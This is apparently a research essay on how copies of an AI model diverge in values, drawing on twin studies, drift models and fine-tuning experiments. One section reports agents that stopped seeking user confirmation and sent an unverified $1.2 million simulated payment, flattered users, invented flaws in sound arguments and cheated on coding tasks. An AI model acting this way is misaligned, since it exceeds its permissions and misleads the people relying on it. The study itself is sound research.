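A preference also has to hold in more than one setting before it resembles a value. Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested 400 flies in round arenas and Y-shaped mazes, at two temperatures, and in light and darkness. Each fly's walking speed was highly consistent when the temperature or the lighting changed, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83, but the correlation between the round arena and the maze was only 0.09. The tendency to avoid the middle of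 the arena, which the researchers used as a sign of anxiety, had correlations of about 0.7 across temperatures and lighting, but only 0.03 between the arena and the maze.

The share of time that a fly spent walking carried over better, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.40 across all three kinds of change. But a fly's walking speed relative to other flies in the round arena barely predicted its relative speed in the maze. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, so a difference between clones measured in only one kind of tank may be a poor guide to anything as general as a value.

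## Should an AI copy be compared with a twin or with the same person later in life?

An AI copy is more like a duplicated adult than like a twin. Identical twins separate as embryos and develop their brains separately, whereas an AI copy separates from the original after training, with its values already in place. Twins are a better model for two AI systems that a company trains separately from the same code, starting from different random weights and using different data.

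How much this matters depends on how much genes determine a person's values. If genes determined values in detail, twins would be nearly as good a guide to AI copies as duplicated adults would be.

### How much of a value is in the genes?

The human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, or about 30,000 for every letter, so the genome can't list the connections one by one. It could still contain compact rules for building them, much as a short computer program can draw a very detailed picture. Researchers disagree about how far such rules specify what someone will care about.

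Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022 as part of their work on aligning AI with human values. It holds that people mostly learn their values from reward. On this view, genes supply fairly simple reward circuits, such as the one that makes sugar pleasant, and most of the brain's fine wiring starts out random. A child who enjoys playing with a friend comes to value the friend. Pope and Turner doubt that genes could build in a fear of death as such, because the idea of death forms in different cells in each brain, so genes have no fixed place to attach the fear.

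The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind too much as a blank slate. Twin studies find genetic influence on political, religious and moral values. Heritability also often rises with age, whereas Miller took shard theory to imply that it should fall as people gain experience. Genes affect the structure of the whole brain, not just its reward circuits. On the fear of death, Miller pointed out that genes build hearts and retinas without a map of the finished organ, because natural selection keeps the variants that work.

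Much of this was a misunderstanding. Shard theory's developers replied that it does not predict any particular heritability, and one of them guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in a typical trait, including values. Their claim was about how genes influence traits. For example, mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution can hardly have built algebra into the brain, so genes presumably affect something more general, such as how well certain parts of the brain learn.

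Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose ideas shard theory draws on, explained why heritability could rise with age even if people learn their values. Suppose Alice's genes make her likely to find authoritarian ideas appealing, but she grows up without hearing any. She may become authoritarian only as an adult, once she has come across them.

Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that people keep learning all their lives, and that inherited rewards keep guiding what they learn. Parents may praise a child a few times a day and can't see the child's thoughts, while the child's own reward system may respond to those thoughts thousands of times a day. A habit that only pleased the parents therefore tends to fade once the child leaves home, though Byrnes allows for exceptions such as childhood accents and some phobias.

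Heritability figures can't show how directly genes shape a value. *Heritability* points out that divorce is heritable, although it depends heavily on a society's customs. The essay also quotes an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises and neglects red-haired children, so they do badly on IQ tests. A twin study there would show that genes for red hair influence IQ, though they have no direct effect on the brain.

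Miller and shard theory's developers still disagree about how specific people's inherited motives are. Miller thinks evolution has shaped many specialised motives, which rely on the environment to develop normally, just as lungs need oxygen to grow. But on either view, each twin has to develop values from the beginning in a separate brain, while AI copies skip that stage.

### An adult duplicated today

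Suppose a machine could duplicate a 40-year-old woman, memories included, and the two women then led separate lives. Nobody can run this experiment, but researchers have often measured how closely people's values match those they held years earlier. If people's scores correlate at *s* with their own earlier scores, we can work out how closely the duplicates' scores should correlate.

Measure scores in standard deviations from the population average, and call the woman's score today X. T years later, people have on average kept a fraction *s* of their earlier score, and the rest of the later score is new. The duplicates' scores are then

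X₁ = sX + e₁ and X₂ = sX + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the new parts. If the women change independently, e₁ and e₂ have nothing to do with each other, and sX is all that the two scores have in common. Across many such pairs, the variance of sX is s² times the variance of X, so the duplicates correlate at s².

For *s* = 0.75, that is 0.56. The duplicates would differ from each other 66% as much as strangers do, while each would differ from the original woman 50% as much, because both duplicates have changed.

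*Personality over Time* (2021), an article on the psychology blog Replication Index, describes a study by Kelly that began with engaged couples in the 1930s and retested them twenty years later, when their values had changed somewhat. In *Authoritarianism as a personality trait*, Ludeke and Krueger (2013) found that twins' authoritarianism scores correlated at 0.74 with their own scores from 15 years earlier. They also cite a study by Bob Altemeyer in which university alumni's scores correlated at 0.59 with their scores as first-year students 18 years before.

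Three studies used Schwartz's model of basic values. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years.

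| Group and measure | Years between surveys | Correlation with own earlier score (s) | Predicted correlation between duplicates (s²) | Difference between duplicates, as a share of that between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins, authoritarianism | 15 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 67% |
| University alumni, authoritarianism | 18 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 81% |
| Young adults, basic values (first interval) | 4 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 72% |
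| Young adults, basic values (second interval) | 4 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 64% |
| German peace activists, basic values | 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 79% |
| Dutch adults, basic values | 12 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 90% |

(The figures for basic values are averages over the values in each study.)

The Dutch prediction is hard to believe because it would make duplicates less alike than identical twins, who correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on basic values. Duplicates would have the same genes and childhood home, as twins do, and would also share decades of memories. The prediction is too low for two reasons.

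One reason is measurement error, which can look like change. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) explains how to separate the two with three surveys, using a model by Heise. Error lowers every correlation by the same factor, the test's reliability, while real change builds up from one survey to the next. If R is the reliability, and real scores correlate at s₁ between the first two surveys and s₂ between the last two, then

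r₁₂ = R × s₁, r₂₃ = R × s₂ and r₁₃ = R × s₁ × s₂

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the reliability, R. In the article's example, the correlations are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256, so R = 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.256 = 0.8.

The Dutch study had seven surveys. Scores correlated at 0.53 on average between one survey and the next, one to three years later, and still at 0.44 over the full 12 years. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was therefore there from the start. Extending the same method to all seven surveys gives a reliability of about 0.55. People's real values would then correlate at 0.44 / 0.55 ≈ 0.80 over 12 years, and duplicates at 0.64. (The method counts a change that disappears before the next survey as error.)

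The other reason is that the duplicates' changes would probably not be independent. Suppose each person has a usual level of some value and fluctuates around it. If a woman's score happens to be unusually high today, it will tend to fall back, and so will her duplicate's. The s² formula treats these two falls as independent, although both scores are returning to the same level.

Research on personality suggests that such a lasting level accounts for much of the difference between people. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) combines retest correlations from many studies in a model. According to Replication Index's *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change over 12 Years* (2019), about 70% of the variance in personality, excluding error, was permanent in this model. The other 30% came from temporary states that correlated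 at only 0.3 from one year to the next.

After several years, only the permanent part of a person's score would still match the earlier score, so people's later scores would correlate at about 0.7 with their earlier ones. Duplicates would share all of the permanent part, so their scores would also correlate at about 0.7 with each other, rather than at the 0.49 (0.7²) given by the s² formula. That formula therefore gives the minimum correlation between duplicates. The maximum is *s* itself, unless the duplicates also have later experiences in common or influence each other.

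For the Dutch adults, the correlation between duplicates after 12 years, corrected for error, would lie between 0.64 and 0.80, so they would differ 45% to 60% as much as strangers do. The German child twins differed 71% as much as strangers, also after correction for error. For authoritarianism, the uncorrected range is 0.55 to 0.74. Identical twins raised together have a correlation of about 0.65 for authoritarianism, and duplicates should be at least as alike as twins, so the correlation for duplicates is probably in the upper half of the range.

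Age also affects how stable values are. Over the 12 years of the Dutch study, people's earlier and later values correlated at 0.34 among Millennials, the youngest generation, and at 0.47 among Baby-boomers. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 over only three years. A copy of a teenager would probably diverge from the original much faster than a copy of a 50-year-old would. By analogy, copies that a developer makes early in training and then trains separately could diverge more than copies of a finished model.

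### How drift builds up

A simple model shows how a difference between copies grows over time. Suppose that in each period a copy keeps a fraction *a* of its departure from the starting point and also receives a random push of typical size σ:

new departure = a × old departure + push

A push from k periods ago has shrunk to aᵏ of its original size. After t periods, the variance of one copy's departure is therefore σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …), with t terms in the brackets. Adding up the series, and doubling the result because the two copies move independently, gives the variance of the difference between them:

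2σ²(1 − a^(2t)) / (1 − a²)

If *a* = 1, pushes never fade and the variance is 2σ²t. The table shows the typical difference between copies when σ is 0.1 population standard deviations.

| Periods since copying | a = 1 | a = 0.99 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of the difference between strangers | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 32% | 30% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 66% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 316% | 71% | 23% |

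With *a* = 1, copies differ as much as strangers after 100 periods and then keep moving apart. With *a* = 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference levels off near 0.32, less than a quarter of the 1.41 for strangers. Over the first few periods *a* has little effect, so σ matters most for copies that run briefly, while *a* matters most for copies that run for a long time.

The kind of feedback that may make mice diverge can raise *a* above 1. If *a* were 1.05, copies would be as different as strangers after about 25 periods.

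The s² formula is the special case of this model in which the pushes are just large enough to keep the population as varied as before (σ² = 1 − a²). In that case, duplicates eventually become as different as strangers, though this may happen slowly. For example, Replication Index cites an estimate that IQ scores correlate at 0.99 from one year to the next once error is removed, which implies 0.67 over 40 years. Duplicates' scores would then correlate at 0.67², or 0.45, after 40 years.

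Researchers cannot work out *a* and σ only from how different copies eventually become. Copies that receive small, lasting pushes (σ = 0.1 and *a* = 0.9) end up as different from each other as copies that receive pushes that are twice as large but fade by half each period (σ = 0.2 and *a* ≈ 0.5). To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to know how long a difference lasts.

The best estimate of *a* for a human value comes from the young Minnesota women's religiousness. After correction for error, nonshared influences four or five years apart correlated at about 0.7, which means that roughly 92% of a departure survived each year. Those influences accounted for about 0.10 of the variance at age 14. If twins' differences had levelled off by then, σ would be √(0.10 × (1 − 0.92²)) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations a year. So σ = 0.1 and *a* = 0.9 are fairly realistic for religiousness if each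 period is a year.

In the personality model, *a* is only 0.3 per year for temporary states, but σ is about 0.5. Within a year, duplicates would differ about half as much as strangers do, and the difference would hardly grow after that.

The German activists' answers also suggest that people's values fluctuate more than they move steadily in one direction. About 45% of the variation in their scores over 18 years came from differences between the same person's answers at different times. Steady individual trends, such as a move towards tradition, explained only 3% to 6% of the variation. The rest was a mixture of temporary changes and error.

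Other findings bear mainly on σ. Researchers looking for what makes siblings differ found that each experience they measured explained very little, so the typical effect of any one experience must be small. Even a major event may not change people's values much. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, participants' answers in two surveys correlated at 0.71 to 0.78, and average scores hardly changed. But the whole country went through the pandemic, so this is weak evidence about experiences that happen to only one of two duplicates.

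In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to conversations with language models. They asked models to keep rewriting a passage in an academic style, but gave later instructions that favored a chattier one. At each turn, they measured how far a model's next-word predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The gap fluctuated but did not keep growing over eight turns.

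In their fitted equations for Llama 3.1 70B, the size of the gap at one turn had almost no influence on its size at the next, which would make *a* close to 0. This shows that the gap did not build up. The researchers interpret it as a force that restores the model's behaviour, but random variation around a fixed level would give the same result. In a separate task, where models played customers with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard, reminding them of the goal reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%. These experiments measured how well models followed instructions over short conversations, and a model could stop following a word limit without any change in its values.

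### Fresh copies or experienced ones

An operator who wants copies to keep the same values could replace them before they have time to change. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed this for emulations, which are hypothetical software models of individual human brains. The operator would save an emulation when it was rested and at its most productive, start a copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, a copy could first learn the job, and the operator would then save it again and start further copies from the new state.

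The same method could keep copies loyal. The operator would thoroughly test copies of one saved state, including in staged situations, and then run as many more copies of that state as the work required. Each would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before its values could change. Shulman suggests that such copies could staff a police force or an army without ever drifting from their original views. This might help enforce a treaty or a democratic constitution, but it could also make a dictatorship permanent.

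Emulations might accept deletion for different reasons. Some people think that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so that being replaced by a copy from the night before would be no worse than forgetting an evening. Others care about their own survival but care more about a cause. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. The second reason depends directly on the copies still having the same values.

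In the drift model, replacing copies every k periods keeps t at or below k. If σ = 0.1, *a* = 1, and the operator replaces copies every ten periods, the copies differ at most 32% as much as strangers do, even if the operation runs for centuries.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that constantly replacing copies would lose much of what they learn. Suppose one copy spends a year on tax law and another spends it caring for hospital patients. There may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both sets of skills. The operator could start again from whichever copy was best on average, but that copy might be much worse at each job than the one that had specialized in it.

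If the operator keeps the specialists instead, their values may diverge. Hanson doubts that a mind's values are like a small file that stays fixed while the rest of the mind adapts. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights and contracts, without sharing values. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing.

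Shulman's proposal allows for some learning. An operator could train thousands of copies in different ways and use the best performers as the basis for the next generation. But the new generation might start with slightly different values from the last. In that case, replacement would keep the copies similar to one another while the whole line moved away from the original, unless the operator also tested the values of each new starting point.

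Hanson accepts a limited version of Shulman's idea. Because training is expensive, all the workers doing a certain range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and they will find it somewhat easier to agree on values. But Hanson sees no reason to expect this to produce much more cooperation on a larger scale.

Current AI models already work much like this, since one trained model does many kinds of jobs. They also make part of the dilemma easier to avoid, because a copy can write down what it has learned for a fresh copy to read, while the weights stay fixed. Hanson's objection still applies if lessons and priorities are hard to separate. A note that "the client cares more about speed than about testing" could help the next copy do its job but also lead it to value careful work less.

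### Ageing, resets and retraining

People's values change partly because their bodies and roles do. Leijen and colleagues cite Schwartz's list of the likely causes of change in adults, which includes physical decline, life events such as becoming a parent, wars and economic crises. Two duplicated people would share many of the changes that come with age. Among the German activists, for example, the average importance of conservation values rose by about 0.4 standard deviations between the ages of 28 and 46. Shared changes like this would move both people away from the original's values without making them much less similar to each other. AI copies don't go through puberty or grow old, so they may stay closer to the original's values than duplicated people would, but they may not be much more similar to each other.

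AI copies also lack the inherited rewards that, in Byrnes's account, guide what people learn throughout life. This hardly matters for a copy with fixed weights, because it can change only through its context. An operator can undo all of that change at once by deleting the context, which amounts to setting *a* to zero. Nobody can do this to a person. But if a developer keeps training the copies separately, their weights change too, and there may be nothing except the training itself to pull them back towards the original.

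Retraining can also change an AI much faster than life changes a person. Unlike a parent, a developer chooses exactly what to reward and can reward it many thousands of times in a short period. People's retest correlations therefore don't set an upper limit on σ for an AI.

Deliberate training can also push a copy repeatedly in one direction. In the drift model with *a* = 1, a hundred pushes of 0.1 standard deviations would move a copy by 10 standard deviations if they all went the same way, but typically by only 1 if they were random, because random pushes partly cancel out. Two copies trained in opposite directions could soon differ far more than any two strangers.

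## How far have copies of one AI model been seen to diverge?

Copies of one AI model have diverged a long way in experiments where researchers trained them on different data or gave them different notes. When the copies differed only through chance, their opinions stayed much closer, although their skill at a task could still differ a lot. None of the experiments put copies through long, separate deployments and then gave them all the same test of values.

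Chance affects how copies diverge, whether through further training or only through their context and notes. Training usually presents examples in a random order, and a running model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so researchers can measure the effect of chance by giving copies the same data with different seeds, much like keeping clonal fish in matching tanks.

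### When does a network settle on a solution?

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues partly trained networks to classify images, then made two copies of each. They finished training both copies on the same pictures, but in different random orders and with different random alterations.

Two networks can be equally accurate with very different weights. To find out whether the copies had reached the same kind of solution, the researchers blended their weights:

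W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the copies' weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. The copies lie in the same region of solutions if every blend makes about as few errors as they do, but if the blends do much worse, a barrier separates the copies. The researchers did not count a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as a barrier.

In all but the smallest kind of network, copies that split before any training were separated by a barrier so high that some blends of them did no better than guessing. But copies of a network called ResNet-20 ended in the same region if they split after 3% of training, and copies of the larger ResNet-50 did if they split after 20%.

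Copies that split later also had less training left to diverge in. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave some copies a full course of training after the split. The barriers were the same as before.

Networks that split early ended up much further apart than networks that split later, which supports comparing an AI copy with a duplicated adult. However, copies in the same region can still make different mistakes, and these copies had all learned from the same pictures. Frankle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter in which copies learned from separate sets of handwritten digits and still ended up in the same region, but those networks were small and the task was easy.

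In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) investigated why networks stay near the solution they reached in training. A curved path of low error often connects even networks from separate training runs, but continued training rarely moves a network along that path.

The reason seems to be that the valley gets narrower away from each camp. Suppose y is a network's position along the valley, x is its distance from the valley floor, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls, so that the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is ½g(y)x². Training jolts the network at random, and jolts across a narrow valley raise the loss more than jolts across a wide one. Averaged over many jolts of strength T, this produces a force along the valley of

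−T × g′(y) / g(y)

where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls get steeper. The force pushes the network towards wider ground, and it disappears if there are no jolts.

To test this, Di Carlo and colleagues placed image classifiers partway along a path and kept training them. The networks moved back to one end, even when this meant a slightly higher loss. They moved faster when the researchers made training more random.

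In the drift model, a force like this would keep *a* (the fraction of a departure that survives each period) below 1. But the researchers had confined the networks to the path, and without that restriction the networks moved off in other directions. The task also stayed the same throughout. Training two copies for different jobs changes the landscape, so each may be drawn towards a different place.

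### An adoption study of language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. If they fine-tune one pretrained model in several ways, the resulting versions are copies that have kept learning.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, much as an adoption study separates the influence of genes from that of the home. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination.

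The researchers then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. The versions grouped mainly by pretrained model. Versions of the same model differed 89% as much as versions of different models, while versions that shared instruction data differed 96% as much as versions that did not. By the formula used for twins, these figures imply correlations of about 0.2 and 0.07.

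Sharing a pretrained model therefore mattered more than sharing later training, but neither made the versions very alike. Chance was part of the reason, since a bias was close to zero with some random seeds and much stronger with others.

Two models are a very small sample, and these two also differ in design. Itzhak and colleagues also found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But cognitive biases are habits of reasoning, and a model's habits could change without its values changing.

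### Training copies on different opinions

Opinions seem to depend more on the fine-tuning data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four pretrained models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains artificial instructions and answers. They tested the models repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

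Fine-tuning a small version of Llama 3 on WildChat raised its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning another copy on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Both copies started from the same weights, so they ended up 0.37 apart in neutrality. With WildChat, most of the change came in the first 9% of training.

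The copies had picked up the leanings of their training data. Among the relevant examples the researchers sampled, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Some of this may be style, since the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and a copy trained on them may have learned to sound noncommittal.

Developers often follow fine-tuning with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers marked as better and worse. With a popular dataset, this changed the probability of a neutral stance by 0.05 to 0.24, depending on the method and which of three topics the questions covered. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, though 0.24 is more than half of WildChat's effect on answers about immigration. They found that the better and worse answers in these preference datasets mostly take similar stances.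 When they built pairs with opposite stances, one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53.

### Separating chance from data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied both the data and the random seed, which makes it possible to compare the two. They used American survey questions on which the most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving one group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They scored each trained copy by

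agreement with Democrats = D / (D + R)

where D and R are the numbers of answers that matched the Democrats' and the Republicans' most common answers.

Copies of Llama 3.1 8B ended up with scores from 0.00 to 0.99. Training also exaggerated moderate differences in the data. A copy trained on 60% Democratic examples scored 0.72 and one trained on 40% scored 0.26, so a 20-point gap in the data became a 46-point gap in the answers.

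Chance had a much smaller effect. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the typical standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the method. For ordinary fine-tuning of Llama it was 0.042, so two copies trained on the same data would typically differ by about 0.06 (0.042 × √2).

These figures can be turned into something like a twin correlation. The 11 training sets have a variance of 0.10 in their share of Democratic examples, and the copies' scores varied at least that much. Even the largest effect of chance adds only 0.076² ≈ 0.006. Across all the training sets, two copies trained on the same one would therefore correlate at about

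0.10 / (0.10 + 0.006) ≈ 0.94

or higher. They would differ at most a quarter as much as copies trained on randomly chosen sets. The correlation is so high partly because the sets ran from wholly Republican to wholly Democratic. Copies doing ordinary jobs would probably receive much more similar data, and chance would then account for a larger share of the differences between them.

The scores may also reflect values only in part. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, so the copies had partly learned to choose high or low option numbers. But they had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Pairs of copies trained to lean in opposite directions differed by 29 percentage points on questions the training had not covered, compared with 63 points on questions it had.

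Models trained the same way except for the random seed can differ in skill. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports accuracy on language tasks across five seeds. On the most variable task, the standard deviation was about 4 percentage points (a variance of 18.2). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained to reason in Greek. Runs with two different seeds averaged 76.2 and 68.7 on its tests. For 10% of questions in one run and 41% in the other, the model never gave an answer in the requested form. Changing the seed made more difference than any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tried.

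Whether chance or data matters more therefore depends on how much the data differ. Two copies that work for similar law firms and keep learning from that work might differ mainly because of chance. If one copy learned from work at a law firm and the other from work on a political campaign, the data would probably matter more.

### Do the differences last?

Later training can remove a difference between copies or leave it in place. Liu and colleagues retrained the 11 copies of Llama with scores from 0.00 to 0.99 on further examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, a roughly balanced set of examples brought any of the copies to an even split between the parties, so *a* in the drift model was close to 0. With a common form of preference training, a balanced set left the copies near their earlier scores, so *a* was close to 1.

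Copies can also get the same score on a questionnaire and still differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues took copies that leaned Democratic after two stages of training and told them to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Copies that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 14% for copies that had leaned Democratic from the start.

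Training on another copy's output may make copies more alike. Liu and colleagues took "teacher" models trained to express political views, asked them questions in subjects such as mathematics, and trained smaller models on their answers. Although the answers expressed no political opinions, the smaller models moved slightly towards their teachers' views. Smaller models whose teachers had opposite views ended up 1.5 to 5.6 points apart on the questions that the teachers' training had covered.

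### Copies with the same weights and different histories

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes a simulation of ten agents that shared one model, Llama 2, and started with no memories or assigned personalities. The agents moved around a grid, sent messages to nearby agents and kept a summary of recent events. Before the simulation, a personality test put nine agents in one category and the tenth in another. After 100 steps, the agents fell into five categories.

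The categories exaggerate the change, because several of the agents' early scores were close to a dividing line. The experiment also doesn't separate the influence of the agents' conversations from random variation in their answers. It does show a change shared by all the agents, since none ended in either of the original categories, but the test measured personality rather than values.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger simulation, with fifty agents. All the agents used the same model, but each had a different persona (a written description of a character). They had no assigned task, could contact anyone on three simulated social platforms, and wrote their own memories. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, so each agent had ten different histories.

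Agents tended to form ties with some of the same agents in different worlds. Pairs that formed a lasting tie in at least four of the ten worlds were 1.9 times as common as chance would predict, after allowing for how sociable each agent was. This resembles the way twins' genes can lead them to similar friends. But the pattern was clear only with the main combination of model and personas.

In a separate world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave its memories to ordinary agents, one at a time, without changing those agents' personas. Across 20 pairings, the new memories moved an agent's scores on 105 personality measures about 60% of the way to the authoritarian agent's scores. Swapping personas instead of memories had a slightly smaller effect. An agent restarted with another agent's memories and conversations behaved like that other agent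 from its next turn.

The 60% figure does not show that ordinary experience would change a copy this much, because all 20 pairings used the same extreme agent, whose memories reflected how an authoritarian character had seen the world. On a scale where 1 was that agent's most extreme score, ordinary agents averaged 0.18 from the centre of their group, while an agent with transplanted memories was at 0.66.

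### Notes from harmless work

Copies can also diverge after routine work, even with no unusual character to imitate. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an ordinary job, let them write notes about it, then tested them in a new session on a task where the notes should not have mattered. The table compares copies of several of Anthropic's Claude models with and without notes.

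| Earlier request from the user | What the copy did later | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores | Took a high-stakes action in everyday life without checking with the user | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% |
| The same | The same | Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 58% |
| Be kind after a painful event | Preferred the weaker of two poems when the user had written it | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
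| Be critical, because earlier feedback missed errors | Claimed to find flaws in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Repair outdated software tests | Cheated on a coding task that it could not complete honestly | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

For example, during a file clean-up, a user told an agent that it didn't need to keep checking. The agent wrote a note that it should not ask for confirmation, and later sent a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. A newer model, Fable 5, cheated barely more with notes than without, but notes about being critical still made it claim flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

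Much of the problem came from how the agents wrote their notes. Of 599 notes about permission, 93% were broader than what the user had said. The raw transcript of the same conversation also led to unsafe actions, but usually fewer. In another version of the experiment, the user said only that speed should be the priority for that job, but just 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to that job. Sonnet 4.6 then acted without asking the user in more than half of the high-stakes scenarios. The notes had passed on priorities as well as lessons, as one would expect from Hanson's argument.

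The notes were the planned difference between the conditions, but chance affected what the agents wrote. After the same kind of request, some agents wrote a note stating a permanent rule, some wrote a note without one, and some wrote no note. Two copies could therefore have the same conversation and still behave differently a week later.

These changes concerned how the models carried out tasks. A copy that stops asking for permission may give less weight to caution, or it may still want to serve the user but misunderstand what the user wants. The difference matters if one copy is to replace another, because a misunderstanding should disappear once someone corrects it. Liang and colleagues' experiments don't show which explanation is right.

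### Changes in how copies describe themselves

Some agents keep a description of their own character and can edit it. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring the original description also restores the original behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and started with a description that called for care and attention to uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers. The agent then saved memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence.

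Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The rating was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, and 7.0 with the new description and memories. After Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, it was 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The figure comes from five tasks and one model, so it is only a rough guide, and it measures style. The agent may also have been acting on information about users in its memories. To reset a copy, an operator has to delete its memories as well as restore its instructions.

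*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring values. The researchers placed 25 characters, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each character had a written statement of its values and moral limits, and could revise it after enough important events. The researchers ran the world nine times, with three levels of scarcity and three random seeds.

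The same character could have very different histories. Hale, for example, rewrote its statement five times in one run but died before it could reflect in six others. Since both the seed and the scarcity of water varied, Hale's nine histories don't show how much of the difference was due to chance.

Some of the changes were similar across characters. Of the 111 moral limits they added, 27 were promises not to deceive themselves. For example, a character called Seraveth promised not to "rationalize inaction as strategy". The model's training or the instructions for reflection might explain this similarity. Ng and colleagues warn that a new statement does not show that a model has acquired a lasting value or changed its actions.

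### An experiment to match the twin studies

A proper comparison with twins would need many copies, long and varied deployments, and the same test of values for every copy. It would also need many starting models. If every copy came from the same model, the correlation between paired copies would be about zero even if they had hardly changed, because the pairs would not differ consistently from one another.

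Researchers could take 50 models with different values and make several copies of each. Some copies of each model would spend months in different jobs, such as nursing support and military planning, while keeping their own notes or continuing to train. Others would do the same job with different random seeds. At the end, every copy would take the same questionnaire twice.

Suppose that four things contribute independently to the scores: the starting model (S), the deployment (D), lasting effects of chance (R), and measurement error (M). As shares of the total variance, they add up to 1. Three correlations are then enough to separate them:

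| Pair of scores | Closest comparison in people | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model in different deployments | Identical twins raised apart | S |
| Copies of one model in the same deployment | Identical twins raised together | S + D |
| One copy tested twice | One person tested twice | S + D + R |

If the correlations were 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, for example, the starting model would account for 60% of the variance, deployment for 15%, lasting chance for 15% and error for 10%. Copies in different deployments would differ 63% as much as unrelated models. With one pair from each of 50 models, the 95% range around a correlation of 0.60 would run from about 0.4 to 0.75, so the researchers would need more models for a precise answer.

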